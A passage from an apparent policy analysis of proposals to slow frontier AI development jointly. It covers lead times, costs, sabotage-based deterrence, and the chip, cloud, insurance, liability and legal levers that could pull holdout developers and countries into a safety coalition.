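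The two countries could not ignore other countries. Scher and his co-authors think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if nobody enforced the halt globally. Adding China would still extend the lead from months to about two years. Under the formula, developers working at half speed could make a two-year lead last four years, giving safety researchers two extra years, the upper end of what Amodei wants.

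Under the plan, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. The halt could last decades, during which people would forgo whatever medicines and other benefits stronger AI might have brought. Scher and his co-authors accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. An accelerationist who thinks extinction is much less likely has little reason to accept them. Scher and his co-authors also admit that the political will does not exist, and so far neither government has offered even a modest limit on speed.

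IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines how countries could stop holdouts without their consent by threatening to sabotage any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence. The threat needs no treaty, but a government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack too early and start a war, or attack too late to stop the project. Countries that aren't leading AI powers could also attack. Russia may have more reason to do so than China, because it can't compete in any other way.

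### What could bring holdouts in

A coalition could make staying outside more expensive or joining more attractive, but other people control most of the means:

| Means | Who controls it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | The US government, its allies and chip companies | To limit China's AI, but not to obtain a safety agreement |
| Cloud access | Cloud companies and governments | Apparently never to enforce a safety agreement |
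| Insurance | Insurers, and legislators who could require cover | In nuclear power, but apparently not for frontier AI |
| Customers | Governments and large businesses | The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits |
| Liability | Courts and legislatures | Lawsuits after accidents, including one against OpenAI |
| Law | Congress, the states, the EU and China's government | To require safety reports and tests, but not a slower pace |

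Chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington could make such sales depend on verified safety limits. In December 2025, however, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Access to American chips also becomes less valuable to China as Huawei's chips improve, and China could use the chips it bought to catch up if it later broke the agreement.

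Cloud companies have the most influence over developers that rent their computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power without rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, or a similar measure. But Meta and SpaceXAI own large data centres, so a boycott by cloud companies would hardly affect them. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site, so SpaceXAI, a potential holdout, could threaten to cut off a cautious developer. American cloud companies would also risk antitrust action if they agreed with each other to refuse service to a holdout.

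Insurers can put pressure only on companies that need insurance, and after its share sale, Anthropic could pay for most accidents itself. Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as the United States does for nuclear plants, and insurers might then charge more to developers that refused inspection. Large customers, especially banks and hospitals that would suffer from a careless supplier, could act sooner by buying only from coalition members. But a customer can run an open-weights model on its own computers without going through a supplier.

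Liability works best against companies whose assets a court can reach, which describes Meta and SpaceXAI but not many Chinese developers. Courts could also discourage companies from publishing dangerous weights by making the publisher pay for the harm others do with them. Such a case would be difficult to win, because the victim would have to show that the publisher was responsible for what a stranger did with a modified copy.

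A law is the most reliable way to include the American holdouts. Amodei's November proposals would limit every frontier developer in the country, including those that never supported a slowdown. European law already applies to foreign companies that sell models in the EU, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. China's government could bind DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all at once, probably faster than Congress could bind their American rivals. Including the Chinese companies therefore depends more on reaching an agreement with Beijing than on persuading each company.
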